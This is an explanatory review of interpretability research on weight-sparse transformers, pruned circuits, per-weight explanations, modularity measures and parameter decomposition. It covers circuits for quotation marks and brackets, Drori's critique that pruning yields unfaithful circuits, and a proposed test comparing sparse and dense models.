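In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. A neuron with only a few connections can't easily spread a concept over many other neurons. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero, keeping fewer as training went on. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

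Sparse autoencoders limit how many features are active at once, but overlapping features can still have meaningless weights between them. *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, an informal post about the OpenAI project, explains that setting the weights to zero is a straightforward way to rule out this interference.

To measure the effect, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations. In one, it must decide whether ".add" or "+=" follows a variable, depending on whether the variable holds a set or a string. For each task, they attached an on-off switch to every node, meaning a neuron, an attention channel, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. They then trained the switches to minimise

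task loss + c × (number of nodes left on),

where c sets the penalty for each node. Nodes that were off kept their average activation over the training text. The target loss was 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the correct answer.

The researchers compared a sparse and a dense model that predicted code equally well. The sparse model's circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as the dense model's. Removing a circuit's nodes from the full sparse model severely damaged its performance on the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

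### A circuit that closes quotation marks

One of these circuits selects the single or double quotation mark that closes a string, to match the one that opened it. It has 12 nodes and nine connections.

1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron responds to either kind of opening mark. A second neuron is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal as its key and the second's as its value. Its query is nearly constant, so it always looks for an opening mark.
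3. The head copies the value to the current position, where a positive value favours a double closing mark and a negative one favours a single mark.

If the opening quotation mark receives 95% of the attention and its value is 1 for a double mark or −1 for a single one, the head writes 0.95 or −0.95. In motif terms, the first neuron computes a union and the head copies.

Gao and colleagues checked that they could treat the query as constant. Holding it constant across the whole training text raised the loss by 0.000026 nats, compared with 0.000147 when they set it to zero. The constant therefore avoids about 82% of the loss increase caused by zeroing the query.

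The circuit is less isolated than it looks in its diagram. Its two neurons and two attention channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network, of which the circuit uses nine. Only some of its nodes have a single meaning across the whole training text.

A circuit for closing nested lists is more entangled, but the researchers understood it well enough to predict its mistakes. One head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a later head predicts a double closing bracket if the average is high enough. Two open brackets among ten tokens give the same average as one among five, so the model should treat a long nested list as flat, and the full model did fail on long lists.

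### The price of sparse weights

Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. This is partly because graphics processors are fastest at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and scattered non-zero weights don't fit into such blocks. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the block hardware can do about 989 trillion operations a second, while the general-purpose hardware can do only about 60 trillion. The researchers consider it infeasible to train frontier models this way.

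For a model of a given size, setting more weights to zero makes circuits smaller but predictions worse. Larger models improve this trade-off. With the number of non-zero weights fixed, a wider model made better predictions and had smaller circuits. The researchers have not managed to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

Even these models still spread some concepts across several nodes that also have other functions. Gao and colleagues suggest that a little superposition may always be useful, which would make some entanglement inherent. Alternatively, they suggest that their models, with thousands of neurons per layer instead of millions, may still be too narrow, in which case the entanglement would disappear in wider models.

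Different measures of cleanness can also conflict. When the researchers replaced each activation in a circuit with one of two values, the change generally harmed circuits less in models with more non-zero weights, but those models had larger circuits. Some nodes need more than two values, such as one in the bracket circuit that has separate levels for text outside a list, in a list and in a nested list.

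*Sparse Transformer* (2026) limits how many MLP neurons can be active instead of how many weights are non-zero. It reports that most neurons have a single meaning, and that moderately widening the model can offset the accuracy lost to extreme sparsity. This suggests a way to get clean neurons with fewer resources, though sparse activity alone doesn't remove unwanted weights between them.

### Circuits that pruning creates

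*Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the experiment with models trained on simple stories. Sparse models again usually had smaller circuits, although the advantage was weaker on one of three tasks. But the pruning method could also find circuits for things the model didn't do.

In one test, Drori used pruning to look for a circuit that outputs "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one, in sentences where the sensible answers are "he" and "she". Drori found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with more than 95% accuracy. Predicting "he" and "she" took about 10 nodes, so the model's structure mattered, but a small circuit with good accuracy was not enough to establish what the model computes.

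Another test used sentences such as "When Leo was at the store, Mia urged him", where the pronoun refers to the first person. Drori pruned the model on sentences with one male and one female name. A circuit can solve these by matching the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second's. The full model also gave the correct pronoun 81% of the time when both names had the same gender, so it can't have relied on the second rule. Yet many of the 77 pruning runs that reached the target loss produced circuits that almost always failed on same-gender sentences.

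Drori concludes that the pruning method is flawed, but not necessarily sparse training itself. Most of these tests set pruned nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their average values and checked their circuits by hand. Drori notes that using averages might have produced more faithful circuits, but that these would have had about 100 nodes even for matching a pronoun to a name. Sparse circuits may therefore look simple partly because of the pruning.

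### Explaining one weight at a time

Starting with individual weights avoids this problem because it doesn't require searching for a circuit. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) removed one MLP weight at a time and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a rule for when each weight matters, such as "after a verb of speech".

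The researchers scored each rule f by removing the weight everywhere except where the rule applied. If L₀ is the model's normal loss, L₋ its loss without the weight, and L_f its loss with the weight restored only where f applies, then

recovery(f) = 1 − (L_f − L₀) / (L₋ − L₀).

If removing the weight raises the loss from 2.000 to 2.010, and restoring it only where the rule applies lowers the loss to 2.002, recovery is 0.8. Restoring the weight only where the rule does not apply should recover very little. To pass, a rule had to score at least 0.75 on the first check and at most 0.25 on the second, and apply to no more than half of all tokens. The strictest version of the test required reliable results on ten new pieces of text.

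| Model | Non-zero weights that passed on the original text | Passed reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse code model from Gao and colleagues | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse story model | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense story model | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M (dense) | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The fairest comparison is between Drori's two models, which share an architecture and training text. Sparse training made weights about six times as likely to have a reliable short rule for when they matter. But even in the sparse models, at least 85% of the surviving weights had no such rule, though about a quarter of those with a large effect on the loss did. The rules also don't describe what a weight contributes to the computation.

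### Training for separate modules

Instead of removing most connections, researchers can try to group neurons into modules with few connections between them. One measure of such grouping treats a network as a graph and divides its neurons into clusters. Its normalised cut is

n-cut = Σₖ (weight of connections leaving cluster k) / (total connection weight of neurons in cluster k),

where weights count by size, regardless of sign. If two clusters each have a total of 100, of which 10 leaves the cluster, the n-cut is 0.2. If 40 leaves each cluster, it is 0.8. A lower value means more separate clusters.

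*Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) used this measure to compare trained networks with random ones and with shuffled versions of themselves. Networks trained on random data that they couldn't learn became more clustered only because pruning had removed connections. The study concludes that modularity is a by-product of learning or memorising rather than of the training procedure itself. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021) found that trained networks were often more clustered than random ones. Adding a reward for clustering made multilayer perceptrons more modular with little loss of accuracy.

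Modules can also form without researchers assigning neurons to them beforehand. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) gives neurons positions in space and penalises long connections in networks that learn to make decisions by trial and error. A simple version adds the penalty

λ Σ dᵢⱼ |wᵢⱼ|

to the training loss, where dᵢⱼ is the distance between two neurons, wᵢⱼ is their weight and λ is the strength of the penalty. A weight of 0.5 over a distance of 4 then costs as much as a weight of 2 over a distance of 1, so strong connections tend to be short.

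Such clusters are structural, and the same paper distinguishes them from functional modules, which do identifiable jobs. A cluster might do several unrelated jobs with the same neurons, or two clusters might share one job. Reducing the connections between clusters makes them easier to separate but doesn't make the neurons inside them single-purpose.

*Are Neural Nets Modular?* (2020) tests function more directly. It freezes a trained network and learns which weights to keep for a task:

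w′ᵢ = bᵢ wᵢ, where bᵢ is 0 or 1.

If the kept weights perform task A but not task B, and the remaining weights perform B but not A, the two tasks have separate modules. This is close to the test of separability, but as with Drori's pruning, the mask can select a function that the original network never performed. Drori cites earlier studies in which similar masks, applied to random weights, found networks that performed well on image tasks.

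### Splitting a trained network's weights

Parameter decomposition leaves the network as it is and writes its weights as a sum of simpler pieces. Take the earlier pair of neurons that carry a + b and a − b. Their weight matrix, with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), is the sum of two matrices, one for each input:

| | Weights for neuron 1 | Weights for neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Piece that reads a | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
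| Piece that reads b | (0, 1) | (0, −1) |

If b is zero, the network doesn't need the second piece. Dividing the matrix by neurons would also give two pieces, but the network would need both whenever a or b was active. Parameter decomposition therefore favors the division by inputs, although both neurons are polysemantic.

According to *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), the pieces of a decomposed network must add up to its original weights, each input should require as few pieces as possible, and each piece should be as simple as possible. An earlier method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, largely met these aims in toy networks. Apollo Research reports that the method recovered the weights for individual features in superposition and for individual computations spread over several neurons. But it needed a lot of tuning and sometimes mixed different mechanisms in one piece.

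Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended the approach to a complete language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They divide each weight matrix into pieces that read one direction and write one direction:

W = Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ + Δ,

where v_c is the direction that piece c reads, u_c is the direction it writes, and Δ is a small remainder. An auxiliary network estimates each piece's importance g_c on the current token, from 0 to 1. The researchers then multiply each piece by a number m_c between g_c and 1. An unimportant piece can therefore be anywhere from fully absent to fully present, while an essential one must stay in place.

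The decomposition is trained to preserve the model's output both when the numbers m_c are random and when an optimiser chooses them to do as much damage as possible. Training also penalises high importance, pieces that are important too often, and a large remainder. The numbers chosen by the optimiser are the main addition to the stochastic method, which used only random ones.

These requirements detect pieces that hide each other's effects. Suppose one piece adds 3 to a logit and another subtracts 3. Removing both changes nothing, so both would look unimportant in an ordinary ablation. Removing only one changes the logit by 3, so this method has to count both as important.

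The decomposition used about 10,000 pieces, of which an average of 205 mattered for each token. Making more pieces available hardly changed the number it used, whereas transcoders kept splitting features into narrower ones. This removes one source of disagreement between analyses of the same network, though the comparison covers only one language model.

In the model's second layer, one pair of pieces made several heads attend to recent tokens, so the familiar previous-token motif did not belong to a single head. But one of the two pieces also helped heads find punctuation and line breaks. Removing it would disturb both functions, so the motif still wasn't cleanly separable.

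### How small can a faithful circuit be?

Braun and colleagues traced how their model predicts "her" after "The princess lost", which it does with a probability of 0.586. They searched in two ways for the pieces of the model that this prediction needs. The first search removed everything else and found that six pieces were enough. One group carried the information that the princess is female, and another recognised that "lost" often precedes a possessive pronoun. The second search also required the prediction to withstand damaging combinations of the other pieces, and it kept 150.

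| Pieces kept | Probability of "her" with the others removed | With the most damaging combination of the others |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.895 | Below 0.0005 |
| 150 | 1.000 | 0.443 |

The six-piece circuit gives "her" a higher probability than the original model does because it leaves out pathways that promote other words. It shows clearly what promotes "her", but not how the model arrives at that answer. Braun and colleagues suspect that many published circuits have the same fault, since researchers usually find them by removing the rest of the model.

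The larger circuit is also an imperfect standard. An optimiser with enough steps could break even the full decomposition. The researchers say a faithful decomposition need not withstand every possible attack. Some damaging combinations may have little to do with how the model normally works.

The decomposition also loses accuracy. When the researchers kept only the important pieces, the model's loss rose from 2.71 to between 2.94 and 3.02, a level the original model had reached with about 8% to 12% of its training computation. The method leaves much of the model's ability unexplained, though unlike sparse training, it doesn't make the model itself less capable.

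### The same solution or a different one?

If sparse and dense models use the same motifs, researchers could identify them in a sparse model and then look for them in the models people use. Gao and colleagues think this is plausible. They found that the same tokens were hard or easy to predict for both kinds of model, about as consistently as for two dense models trained from different random starts. Long nested lists also caused errors in dense models, as the researchers had predicted from the bracket circuit in a sparse model.

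But these are only similarities in behaviour, and a much smaller change than sparse training was enough to make networks favour Pizza over Clock for modular addition. Most of the OpenAI models also had no explicit information about token positions, which may have pushed the models towards averaging brackets instead of tracking them in order.

Gao and colleagues tried to link sparse and dense models more directly. They trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, and trained small networks called "bridges" to translate activations between the two at each layer. A run could then begin in one model and finish in the other. When the researchers changed the sparse model's signal for a double quotation mark to the signal for a single one and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to output a single quotation mark. A similar change to a signal for lines ending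 in a colon had a weaker effect.

This shows that the dense model has a signal for the type of quotation mark and uses it. But any model that closes strings correctly must distinguish the two types, whatever circuit it uses. The sparse model had also learned to imitate this dense model, so the result is weaker evidence about sparse models trained on their own.

A better test would use cases where rival algorithms disagree. A dense model that averages brackets should give the same answer for two open brackets among ten tokens as for one among five, while a model that tracks nesting depth should not. Researchers could vary the number of brackets and the length of the text independently to see which algorithm predicts the dense model's answers. They could then change the suspected depth signal inside the dense model and check whether its answer switches at the point the sparse circuit predicts.

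The test would need a second dense model as a baseline, because two ordinary training runs may also differ. If the sparse circuit predicted the effects of these changes as well as a circuit from the second dense model did, sparse training would probably have preserved the solution. If it predicted only the answers to ordinary prompts, the sparse model would have found another way to do the same task. The tasks should also be chosen at random, since Gao and colleagues hand-picked the three circuits they studied for their apparent simplicity.
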